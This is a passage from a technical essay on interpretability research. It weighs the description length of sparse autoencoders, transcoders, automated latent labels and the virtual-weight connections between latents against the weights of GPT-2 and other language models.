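A third way to convey the activations is to send the whole network and the text. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, or roughly a billion bits, and a receiver who has them can compute every activation exactly. If the text takes 5 bits per token, the invented rate from the previous section, this message becomes shorter than the SAE's after about 600,000 tokens (own arithmetic). Whether the SAE saves enough bits to offset sending its decoder therefore depends on the alternative it is compared with.

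### Describing the layer itself

If the sender wants to describe the MLP layer, no saving per token offsets the length of the transcoder, because the sender would transmit either the layer or the transcoder that replaces it only once. In the running example, the transcoder's encoder and decoder contain 38.4 million numbers, which take 307 million bits, while the layer takes 37.7 million bits. The explanation is about eight times as long as the layer (own arithmetic).

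This ratio follows from the shapes of the two objects. A neuron in the MLP layer has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, and a transcoder latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 numbers each. One latent therefore takes as much storage as one neuron, so at the same precision, a transcoder with more than 3,072 latents has a longer description than the layer. With 25,000 latents, the transcoder could use only slightly less than one bit per number to match the layer at 8 bits per number (own arithmetic). Rounding the transcoder more coarsely would shorten its description, but a fair comparison would have to allow coarser rounding of the layer too.

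The hypothetical transcoder is not unusually large. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained one for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, which is also 768 numbers wide. It has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time, and a skip connection. It has 50.9 million weights in total, 10.8 times as many as the layer (own arithmetic).

Someone reading an explanation sees only the labels, though, which are far shorter than the vectors, so it is debatable whether the final sum has to include the vectors.

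### How language models write labels

Nobody can label tens of thousands of latents by hand. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2, and most current methods descend from theirs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source version for SAE latents:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each latent is active and how strongly.
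2. For each latent, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the active tokens and list their strengths.
3. Show the passages to a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) and ask for a short description of what they have in common. This is the label.
4. Give the label to a scoring model, along with 100 passages in which the latent is active and 100 in which it isn't, and see how well the model can predict the latent from the label.

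The scorer can do the last step in several ways. In detection, it judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with certain tokens marked as active, some wrongly, and judges whether the marks are right. In simulation, the oldest method and the one that takes the most compute, it predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths.

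For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.74 on detection, 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.29 on simulation. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, 0.51 and about zero. Labels that a person wrote for 100 latents scored 0.74, 0.75 and 0.36, so replacing Llama with a human made little difference except on simulation. Fifteen per cent of the latents were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the pipeline had no examples of them to give the labeller.

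*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a label, tests it and revises it for up to ten rounds. To test a label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent if the label is right, and similar prompts that should not. The agent's labels scored 91.4 per cent on a combination of the two success rates, compared with 78.3 per cent for an earlier agent, SAGE. These figures come from 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B and can't be compared with fuzzing scores, because the tests are different. The agent uses about 758,000 tokens per latent, so labelling 25,000 latents would take about 19 billion tokens (own arithmetic).

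Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, generate labels without the passages. They insert a latent's direction into a language model as if it were a word and train the model to answer with the label. On latents not used in training, the best such model reached a simulation score of about 0.46, slightly above the 0.43 of the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on. A receiver who has the dictionary and a trained explainer could therefore generate labels without any message from the sender, though they would not be identical to the originals. A language-model judge rated their similarity at about 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

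Labelling is still a weak point in SAE research. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as the slowest stage and the one where the process becomes less reliable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that label-based scores confuse how interpretable a latent is with how well someone has described it, so a low score can mean either that the latent is hard to interpret or that its label is bad.

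### What a short label leaves out

A label of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary takes 20 × log₂ 50,257, or about 310 bits. A decoder vector takes 6,144 bits, about twenty times as many. Labels for all 25,000 latents take about 8 million bits, a fifth of what the MLP layer takes (own arithmetic). Twenty tokens is a little low. EleutherAI, a research group whose members built the pipeline above, measured about 30 tokens of output per label in 2024, which would bring the total to 12 million bits. But English is predictable, so it can be encoded in fewer bits. At 5 bits per token, 20-token labels would take only 2.5 million bits in total (own arithmetic).

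The labels are this short because they rely on the receiver's knowledge of English and the world. A person already has that knowledge, so it adds no bits to the message. If the receiver is a language model, the knowledge is stored in billions of weights, and the 8 million bits are useless without them.

A label also can't replace the vector. If a sender had 310 bits to describe an arbitrary direction in a 768-dimensional space, the best possible description would still leave 57 per cent of the direction's squared length unexplained, by the Gaussian formula for ideal codes (own arithmetic). The directions in a trained dictionary aren't arbitrary, so a receiver who knew the network well could do better. But an ordinary reader couldn't work out a feature's direction in the residual stream from the label "words about buffers".

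Typical labels also omit activation strength, describing only when a latent is active. A simulation score of 0.29 means the predicted strengths account for about 8 per cent of the variance in the true strengths, even after the best linear rescaling (own arithmetic).

The third omission is the borderline cases. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would produce false alarms, while "stop after don't" would miss the cases after "won't". Weak activations are especially hard to cover. In EleutherAI's experiments on GPT-2, they were less closely related to the label than strong ones, and the scoring model made more mistakes on them.

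A label's errors depend partly on which passages the labeller sees. Paulo and colleagues compare two labels for a latent in Gemma 2 9B. The labeller who saw only the strongest activations described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. The labeller who saw a sample of all activations added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The second label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and the first 0.80, although they are about equally long, at 29 and 32 words (own count). For another latent, the strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89, but a label based on the full range described prepositions, articles and words of possession, and scored 0.57.

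Longer labels are therefore not reliably more accurate, at least for these two latents. The scoring methods also ignore length, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, so only the instruction in the prompt encourages short labels. The published scores measure accuracy at whatever length the labeller produced. Assessing description length would also require the accuracy of labels at fixed lengths, such as 10, 20 and 50 tokens.

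Published labels can also be wrong. *ContextBench* (2025), which searches for fluent text that activates a given latent, found a misleading Neuronpedia label on a latent that mostly responded to the number "1".

A label based on what activates a latent may not describe the latent's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues mention a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Liu and colleagues write three descriptions for each latent: what activates it, what it promotes in the output, and how the two are related. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two meanings differed in 70.7 per cent of cases. In their example, a latent is active on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely". If each of the three descriptions took 20 tokens, the labels for the running example would take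 23 million bits, about 60 per cent of the MLP layer (own arithmetic).

### Replacing activations with predictions from labels

If the labels captured everything that matters about when latents are active, a reader could replace the encoder by using the labels to decide which latents are active. The effect of this replacement on the model's loss would measure how much the labels leave out. Such experiments are rare, and the clearest is the one for which Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia transcoder.

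They labelled its latents with the pipeline above. They then gave Llama 3 8B a passage and a label and asked it to rate, on a ten-point scale, how strongly the passage's last token matched the label. Doing this for every latent on each of 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions. For each passage, they kept the 32 highest predictions and passed them to the transcoder's decoder in place of the true activations.

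Llama's raw predictions were much too high, and the model that ran on them performed about as badly as one that had barely begun training. So Paulo and Belrose rescaled each latent's predictions to match the distribution of its true activations. The loss then matched that of a version of Pythia trained on 10 to 15 per cent of its data. Replacing the MLP's output with zeros gave a similar loss. The transcoder with its true activations did better, matching a version trained on 25 per cent. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

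The result is somewhat sensitive to the correction. The labels did beat the zeros when the correction was fitted to the true activations on the test passages, so a larger sample for the correction might have made the labels look better. But a receiver wouldn't have the true activations, and the sender would also have to transmit the correction for each latent.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure to false alarms. On average, predictions from a label correctly rejected about 80 per cent of the cases in which the latent was inactive. With 32,768 latents, that leaves some 6,500 false alarms per token, compared with 32 active latents. A rejection rate of 99 per cent would still leave over 300. In the running example, a label would have to reject 99.7 per cent of inactive tokens to keep false alarms down to 65, the number of active latents (own arithmetic). The problem does not show up in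 detection and fuzzing scores because half of the test passages activate the latent, whereas in real text it is almost always inactive.

Suppose predictions made from a label are correct for 70 per cent (an invented figure) of the tokens on which its latent is active and for 80 per cent of the others. A receiver given the predictions for every latent would still need about 597 bits per token to learn which latents are active, compared with 652 without them. The labels would therefore supply about 8 per cent of the information (own arithmetic, treating latents as independent and predictions as yes or no).

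Better labels might change the outcome, since Paulo and Belrose's labels are fairly old and an 8-billion-parameter model read them. The 91.4 per cent that Liu and colleagues report doesn't show whether better labels would help, because near misses are harder to reject than ordinary text. Even perfect labels would replace only the encoder, however. The experiment kept the decoder, which alone has more than five times as many weights as the layer (own arithmetic).

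### A new description for every activation

Natural language autoencoders do not use a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from those words. Both models start as copies of the network under study and first learn from summaries of the preceding text, after which the reconstruction explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Further training, which rewards accurate reconstruction, raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

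This is direct evidence that words can carry a large part of what is in an activation, but it takes many more words than an SAE label has. One published description of the state of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse is about 230 words long. At one GPT-2 token per word, that is 3,600 bits for a single activation, or 1,150 at 5 bits per token (own arithmetic). The SAE's 1,405 bits are for a much smaller model, so the comparison is rough. The part of the description that is sent only once is also larger, because the model that turns words back into vectors is a copy of the network up to the layer in question. As a description of the network, this method could therefore hardly save anything.

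The descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often match the theme of the text but get details wrong, for example by naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that the training objective doesn't require an explanation. Repeating the preceding text word for word would also let the second model reconstruct the activation, which is the same loophole as in the SAE with one latent per activation.

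Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B suggest that training pushes in this direction to some extent. Reconstruction kept improving during training, but the descriptions became less informative about the methods the model was using to solve mathematical problems. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. Vague sentences are seldom false, so a label can become more accurate by being less specific, and a measure of labels has to count both accuracy and informativeness.

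### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good labelling score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on versions of Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, that had random weights. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) as well or kept them. In another they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they fed the trained model random vectors in place of the embeddings, drawing a new vector each time a token appeared.

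They scored 100 latents per SAE with fuzzing. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that labelling scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough evidence of learned computation, and that researchers should routinely report scores for random networks alongside their own. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks. They suggest two possible causes for the random networks' scores. Text is sparse, since any given word or topic is absent most of the time, and a random network may preserve this structure. Or a random network may make its activations sparser than its inputs,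 as happened in some of their toy experiments. They concede that preserving the input's structure could count as a basic kind of computation, which the SAE then describes correctly.

Random weights cannot be compressed unless the receiver knows how to regenerate them. Yet the latents of a network with random weights get labels that score about as well as those of a trained network. Short, accurate labels are therefore no evidence that the weights themselves have a short description. The labels may be summarising regularities in the text.

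Latents from trained and random networks differ in ways the score doesn't capture. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. In random networks, latents at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. Labels for such latents, such as "the word 'stop'", are easy to write and easily score well. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those latents represent more abstract things. In a separate comparison, Paulo and colleagues randomised the SAE but left the transformer intact, and the median fuzzing score fell to 0.55. An SAE trained on a random network is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than a randomised SAE.

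## The cost of the connections between latents

Someone who has the dictionary and its labels knows what each latent responds to, but not how the latents affect one another. If a latent for Copenhagen is active in an early layer and one for Denmark is active in a later layer, an explanation of the mechanism has to include whether the first drives the second, and how strongly. There are far more pairs of latents than latents, so the connections could become the longest part of the message.

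### Virtual weights

Suppose that transcoders replace the MLPs at two layers of a model. For every active latent s, the earlier transcoder adds the vector f_s d_s to the residual stream, where f_s is the latent's activation and d_s its decoder vector. The later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with the encoder vector e_t of each of its own latents t, adds a bias and applies its activation function. The stream is a sum of vectors, and the dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so latent s contributes

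f_s (e_t · d_s)

to the input of t. The factor V_st = e_t · d_s is the virtual weight from s to t. It works like an ordinary weight between two neurons, except that neither transcoder stores it. In a stream only three numbers wide, with d_s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and e_t = (1, 0.5, 2), the virtual weight is 1.0, and an activation of 3 in s adds 3.0 to the input of t.

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each block, partly by dividing it by its current standard deviation. On a given token, this scales all the contributions to t by the same factor. Apart from this scaling, the virtual weight is the same on every token, so a single number describes the direct connection.

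*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, defines the virtual weight from latent s to latent t in a cross-layer transcoder as the dot product of t's encoder vector, e_t, with the sum of all the decoder vectors that s writes before the residual stream reaches t. The paper distinguishes three routes from s to t. The first is the direct route through the residual stream, which the virtual weight measures. On the second, attention heads carry s's decoder vector, d_s, from one token to another. The third runs through other latents and needs no separate entry because it is a chain of connections already on the list.

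A skip transcoder at a layer between s and t adds another route, because its linear map W_skip also acts on d_s. Ignoring normalisation, the direct connection becomes e_t · (d_s + W_skip d_s). Paulo and colleagues introduced the map because a plain transcoder with few active latents can only apply a low-rank linear map to its input, while the MLP it imitates applies one of fairly high rank. But the map also connects every latent before the layer to every latent after it.

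### SAEs on either side of an MLP

Two ordinary SAEs, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output, have no fixed virtual weights between them. The input is approximately a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, but the MLP applies its nonlinear function σ to that sum before the second SAE reads the result, so the contributions of the separate latents no longer add up. What remains well defined is a slope, the change in output latent i per small change in input latent j. By the chain rule it is

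J_ij = Σₙ (e_i · uₙ) σ′(zₙ) (wₙ · d_j)

where n runs over the layer's neurons, wₙ and uₙ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron n, zₙ is its input and σ′ is the slope of σ. The slopes for all pairs make up a matrix, the Jacobian. Two of the three factors are fixed, but σ′(zₙ) depends on the token. With ReLU it is 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for the rest, so the connection is a sum over whichever neurons happen to be on. If one neuron contributes +2 and another −2, the connection is 2 on tokens that switch on only the first neuron and zero on tokens that switch on both.

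A transcoder avoids this because its latents replace the neurons, which leaves no nonlinear function between the decoder of one transcoder and the encoder of the next. But it gives a different kind of explanation. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out that a transcoder latent shows that the MLP does some computation related to a concept, while a connection between two SAEs shows which input latents an output latent came from. They know of no meaningful way to compare the two numerically.

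### Counting the pairs

Two dictionaries of 25,000 latents each have 625 million pairs between them. At 8 bits each, the virtual weights for these pairs take 5 billion bits, about 130 times as many as the MLP layer's own weights. If all twelve layers of GPT-2 small had such transcoders, the 66 pairs of layers would have 41 billion virtual weights. These would take 330 billion bits, compared with about one billion for the network's own weights (own arithmetic).

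Transmitting the matrix in this form would be wasteful. Every entry is the dot product of two vectors of 768 numbers, so the matrix has rank at most 768, and the encoder and decoder that generate it take only 307 million bits. A receiver who already has both transcoders needs no further message, because the connections can be computed from vectors already counted in the dictionary's description length.

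A reader can't see the connections directly from the two factors. To find out what feeds one latent, they would have to compute 25,000 dot products of 768 terms each, and almost none of the results would be zero. The same objection applies to the original weights, which also determine everything the layer does. An explanation has to keep small the number of bits a person must read, which is different from the number needed to specify the connections.

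### The break-even for a sparse list

A readable account would list a few connections for each latent and treat the rest as zero. If the sender goes through the later latents in order, each connection takes log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits to identify the earlier latent and 8 bits to give the strength. The total is 22.6 bits per connection, compared with 8 for an entry in the full table, where an entry's position already identifies the latents.

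Such a list could replace the vectors, because a receiver who knows which tokens and latents feed each latent, and how strongly, can compute the activations without any encoder or decoder vector. The list can therefore be compared directly with the layer's 37.7 million bits. It is shorter if it has fewer than 1.67 million entries, which is about 67 connections per latent, or 0.27 per cent of the possible connections (own arithmetic).

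The exact threshold depends on the code and on what else the budget has to cover (all rows own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Connections per latent at break-even |
|---|---|
| Basic list, one earlier dictionary | 67 |
| Each latent's sources sent as an unordered set | 85 |
| Basic list, with 20-token labels paid from the same budget | 53 |
| Basic list for a latent in the last layer, with eleven earlier dictionaries to draw on | 58 |

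The 58 connections in the last row are the total for all eleven dictionaries, so the latent can have only about five inputs from each. No row includes connections through attention.

### Interference weights

Shortening the list by keeping only the largest virtual weights works badly, because a matrix of rank 768 cannot have 625 million independent entries. Vectors that share a space of 768 dimensions overlap by accident. Two random unit vectors have a dot product of about 0.036 in magnitude. Among 25,000 of them, the largest accidental overlap with a given latent would be about 0.15 (own arithmetic), which would be indistinguishable from a real connection of that strength.

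Such accidental connections are called interference weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) defines them as interactions through the residual stream that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Many are irrelevant because the two latents are never active together, so the connection has no effect, however large it is. Ameisen and colleagues show the largest virtual weights of a latent that promotes the names of games, in an 18-layer model. Many of these weights connect it to latents with no clear relation to games.

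Turner and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a model small enough to measure every connection, a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". The last input token is "IN", and its largest virtual weight to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The example involves only tokens and no learned dictionary, so a poorly trained transcoder cannot be the cause.

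To separate useful connections from interference, they measure two properties of each virtual weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from a source with activation s to output token j, the estimate is

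½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

where p_j is the probability the model gives to j. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but p_j is tiny whenever "IN" is the current token, because other paths through the model vote against "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, the top connections from "IN" are all plausible continuations in capitals, with E in second place.

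Some large virtual weights are helpful rather than interference. One latent in the same model responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights all helpfully promote the Chinese full stop or the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A reader can't tell from the virtual weights alone whether a latent's large weights are helpful or interference. That information is in the data, and the sender has to use it to choose the list.

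### Weighting connections by co-activation

Measuring the effect of every connection on the output takes too much computation in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper substitute, which multiplies each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two latents fire together. Their simpler version, the expected residual attribution, is

ERA = V_st × average of (f_s if t is active, otherwise 0)

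with the average taken over all tokens. It gives the mean strength of the direct connection in actual use. A second version gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have mixed meanings:

TWERA = V_st × average of (f_s f_t) / average of f_t

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Both versions set a connection to zero if its latents never fire together. Re-sorting the games latent's connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list, and many more of the connections made sense.

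The co-activation statistic is informative simply because latents rarely fire together. If the latents in the running example fired independently, a given pair would fire together on about 7 tokens in a million (own arithmetic). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights connecting latents that never fired together over millions of tokens.

However, some virtual weights that are close to zero get a high TWERA because their latents often fire together. Their ranking then depends more on co-activation than on the network's weights, and two latents that respond to the same phrase can look connected when neither drives the other. Inhibition is a more serious problem. If one latent reliably suppresses another, the two are never active together, so both formulas set the connection to zero even though it may matter a great deal. Any filter based on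 co-activation will tend to delete such connections. Ameisen and colleagues found an inhibitory circuit in Haiku, in which latents for familiar names suppress latents for being unable to answer.

Weighting connections by co-activation also turns an explanation of the network into an explanation of its behaviour on a particular dataset. The sender transmits only the connections that are kept, not the co-activation statistics, so the list can be much shorter. However, a connection that is never used on this dataset may matter on other text.

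The alternative is to restrict the dataset explicitly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights among these latents were interpretable without reweighting. Latents for one of the numbers feed latents that act as entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these feed latents for properties of the sum. For the 18-layer model, they show the connections among 2,931 latents that are prominent on such sums. Even for this one elementary skill, the latents can form up to 4.3 million pairs (own arithmetic). Outside such narrow domains, Ameisen and colleagues found global connections mostly hard to understand.

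### How many connections a small transformer needs

The break-even of 67 connections per latent is useful only if we also know how many connections a model needs. Turner and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 latents to the MLP of their small transformer and rewrote the whole model as virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output tokens. The rewritten model includes the transcoder's error as a correction on each token, so before pruning it reproduces the original exactly. It has 331 million weights, more than a hundred times as many as the original.

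They then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The last column below compares the description length of the remaining virtual weights with that of the original model, assuming 8 bits per weight and the best possible code for the positions of the remaining weights (my arithmetic).

| Virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss (nats) | Length relative to the original model |
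|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 182 million | 0.0001 | 77 times |
| 30 per cent | 99 million | 0.01 | 47 times |
| 15 per cent | 50 million | 0.07 | 26 times |
| 1 per cent | 3.3 million | severe | 2.3 times |

The model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing, so a rise of 0.07 reverses about 1.4 per cent of the model's improvement over guessing (own arithmetic). Most virtual weights are clearly dispensable. But when only 1 per cent are kept, which is roughly the number of weights in the original model, the pruned model performs badly, and its list of weights is still more than twice as long as the original's because it must also include their positions.

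A better ranking might help, but probably not enough. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens each, and 47.6 per cent had a positive average, so a list of every helpful weight would be enormous. In the sample, 2.43 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent account for 99 per cent. Keeping 2.43 per cent of the weights would still take about five times as many bits as the original model (own arithmetic). The 2.43 per cent figure is also an extrapolation, since they measured each weight on its own and removing many at once can have effects that the separate measurements miss.

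If the same densities held in the running example, 15 per cent would mean 3,750 connections per latent from a single earlier dictionary, or 56 times the break-even, and 2.43 per cent would mean about 600, or nine times the break-even (own arithmetic). The example has a different shape and the measured model is tiny, so these multiples could be far off. Turner and colleagues trained the model on only 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when they stopped. Some of their transcoder's latents also have several meanings, which would add connections.

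They attribute the density to the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. For example, a model might follow the rule that a token that ends a word is followed by one that begins a word. Written token by token, this rule takes millions of connections, but with one latent for each of the two classes, it takes one connection plus a list of each class's members. They expect finding better units to help more than better pruning. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet found such units for a whole language model.

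### Training for few connections

Standard SAE training does not reward sparse connections, so Farnik and colleagues add a term that does. They train two top-k SAEs together, one on the input x of an MLP and one on its output y, and minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|

where the last term penalises the entries of the Jacobian. They call the result a Jacobian SAE.

Computing the penalty naively would be impractical, because with about 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens per training step, the Jacobians have about a trillion entries. But only k latents are active on each side for each token, so at most k² entries per token matter, or 1,024 for the k of 32 used in the Jacobian SAE paper. The paper also derives a formula that computes these entries with only three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on the smallest Pythia model took 72 minutes, compared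 with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two ordinary SAEs.

In tests on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. It doesn't produce exact zeros, so Farnik and colleagues count entries above a threshold such as 0.01. A larger λ gives a sparser Jacobian but a worse reconstruction. Almost all of the loss in reconstruction quality occurs in the output SAE, and they don't explain why. With λ at about 0.5 on the largest model, the Jacobian was far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the language model's loss was only slightly worse. Labelling scores stayed about the same. The pairs of latents with the largest entries generally made sense together, although Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting such pairs a subtle problem that they have not solved.

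The sparsity of connections also distinguishes trained transformers from random ones, which labelling scores did not do in Heap and colleagues' comparison. The Jacobian is substantially sparser in the trained network, and the penalty increases its sparsity much more there. This suggests that the sparsity reflects something the network learned, and not merely the statistics of text.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so an input latent with a near-zero entry could still have a large effect when its activation changes a lot. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from the activations of input latents, which have a median of 2.5. For 97.7 per cent of the pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount expected from the slope. Most of the functions from one input latent to one output latent were straight lines.

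A fixed list of connections requires each straight line to have the same slope on every token. The check doesn't establish this, because it varies one latent while the others keep their values on a single token, and the slope may differ on another token. The sparsity figures are also averages over tokens, so the full list can be long if each token uses few connections but different tokens use different ones. If the sender transmitted the slopes separately for each token, the running example would need up to 65 × 65, or 4,225, of them. At 8 bits each, these would take up to 33,800 bits, 24 times as many as the active latents themselves (own arithmetic). Comparing Jacobian SAEs with the break-even would require counting the distinct pairs that are ever strongly connected and measuring how much each slope varies.

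Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, a more recent design that Turner and colleagues describe among related work, apply the same idea to virtual weights, which don't vary. Training switches off most of these weights, so each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. This addresses interference directly, because the transcoder has to work without the accidental connections. It also produces exact zeros, so the number of remaining connections per latent could be used directly in the calculation above. We would then need to know how much accuracy the transcoder loses when that number falls below about 67.

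### Attention

The connections so far are within a single token, but attention heads add two kinds of connections between tokens. At each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of what it reads at those tokens to the residual stream.

The output-value part of a head determines what it moves. If W_OV is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads, latent s on an earlier token contributes

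share × f_s × e_t · (W_OV d_s)

to latent t on the current one. This is a virtual weight again, with one value for each pair of latents and each head. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, so a single attention layer between two dictionaries adds 7.5 billion possible connections (own arithmetic). If one takes the shares as given, the rest is linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses this in GPT-2 small, where inserted SAEs and transcoders make the output-value and MLP circuits strictly linear and remove the need for approximations.

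The query-key part determines where the head looks, and there each term involves two latents at once. The score between the current token and an earlier one is the dot product of a query, W_Q h, and a key, W_K h′, where h and h′ are the residual streams at the two tokens. When both streams are sums of latents, the score (leaving aside biases, normalisation and a constant factor) becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ f′ⱼ (W_Q dᵢ) · (W_K dⱼ)

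Each term multiplies the activation of a latent on the current token by the activation of a latent on the earlier token. A connection in this part therefore means something like "when the current token is a title and the earlier token came after the same title, attend to the earlier token". Its effect depends on what the output-value part moves, so a full account of one step can involve four latents: two that set how much attention the earlier token gets, and two that the output-value part connects.

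Bloom's SAE reads the residual stream, so its dictionary can supply the directions here in place of a hypothetical one. With 25,000 latents, each head has 625 million query-key pairs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 90 billion. For a single pair of tokens, 4,225 of a head's terms are active. The head's query and key matrices hold only 98,304 weights, or about 786,000 bits. At 22.6 bits per entry, a list of pairs must have fewer than 35,000 entries, or about 1.4 per latent, to be shorter than the matrices (own arithmetic). This limit is much stricter than the MLP's because the head's matrices are so small.

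Most published explanations avoid this added description length by leaving out the query-key part. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention shares at their values on a given prompt, which keeps everything linear but can remove the interesting part of the explanation. In their example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and their method shows only that it does so because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the head attended to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. They note that one could attribute scores to pairs of latents, but this would increase complexity quadratically. They also note that a single behaviour may be spread over several heads, so that no head makes sense alone.

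In the small transformer of Turner and colleagues, attention accounts for 273 million of the 331 million virtual weights (own arithmetic from the paper's dimensions), although the model has only four heads in one layer. One of its latents shows why direct paths and paths through attention can't be interpreted separately. The latent fires on line breaks in computer code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is small, and its largest direct weights come from positions in the text. These position weights have almost no effect, because an opposite contribution through attention cancels most of their variation. The latent relies instead on attention to detect code, and on strong negative weights from other kinds of white space to stop it from firing on them.

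Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, treat why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding a circuit, and trace it separately for each prompt. A description of one prompt needs only the pairs of latents active there, so it is far shorter than a global list, but each new prompt needs its own description.

### Transformers with sparse weights

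One can also avoid virtual weights by training a network with few connections from the start. According to Turner and colleagues' summary, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, then pruned them further to isolate the circuit for each task. The connections in such a network are its own weights, so one can count them directly. If one weight in a thousand were nonzero in a layer the size of GPT-2 small's MLP, the layer would have about 4,700 connections, and describing them, including their positions, would take 92,000 bits instead of 37.7 million (own arithmetic, with an invented density). Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that larger models improve this trade-off. A sparse model as capable as GPT-2 small would thus need to be larger, which would offset part of the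 saving, and its description would not explain GPT-2 because it would be a different network. Drori repeated the experiment and found that some of the small circuits, though easy to read, were unfaithful to the sparse model's actual computation.

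## Interactions that pairwise connections leave out

A list of connections gives one strength for each pair of latents. Adding these strengths fails to predict the combined effect of latents that act through a neuron with a threshold. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1, so its output stays at zero until its input exceeds 1, and latents A and B each add 0.7 to the input. Neither latent changes the output alone, but together they raise the input to 1.4 and the output to 0.4. If the list correctly gives each latent's separate effect as zero, adding the two predicts zero for the pair as well.

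Transcoders avoid this error because their latents replace the neurons, but SAEs and crosscoders leave the neurons in place. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE latents are typically combinations of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which can make circuits through an MLP intractably large.

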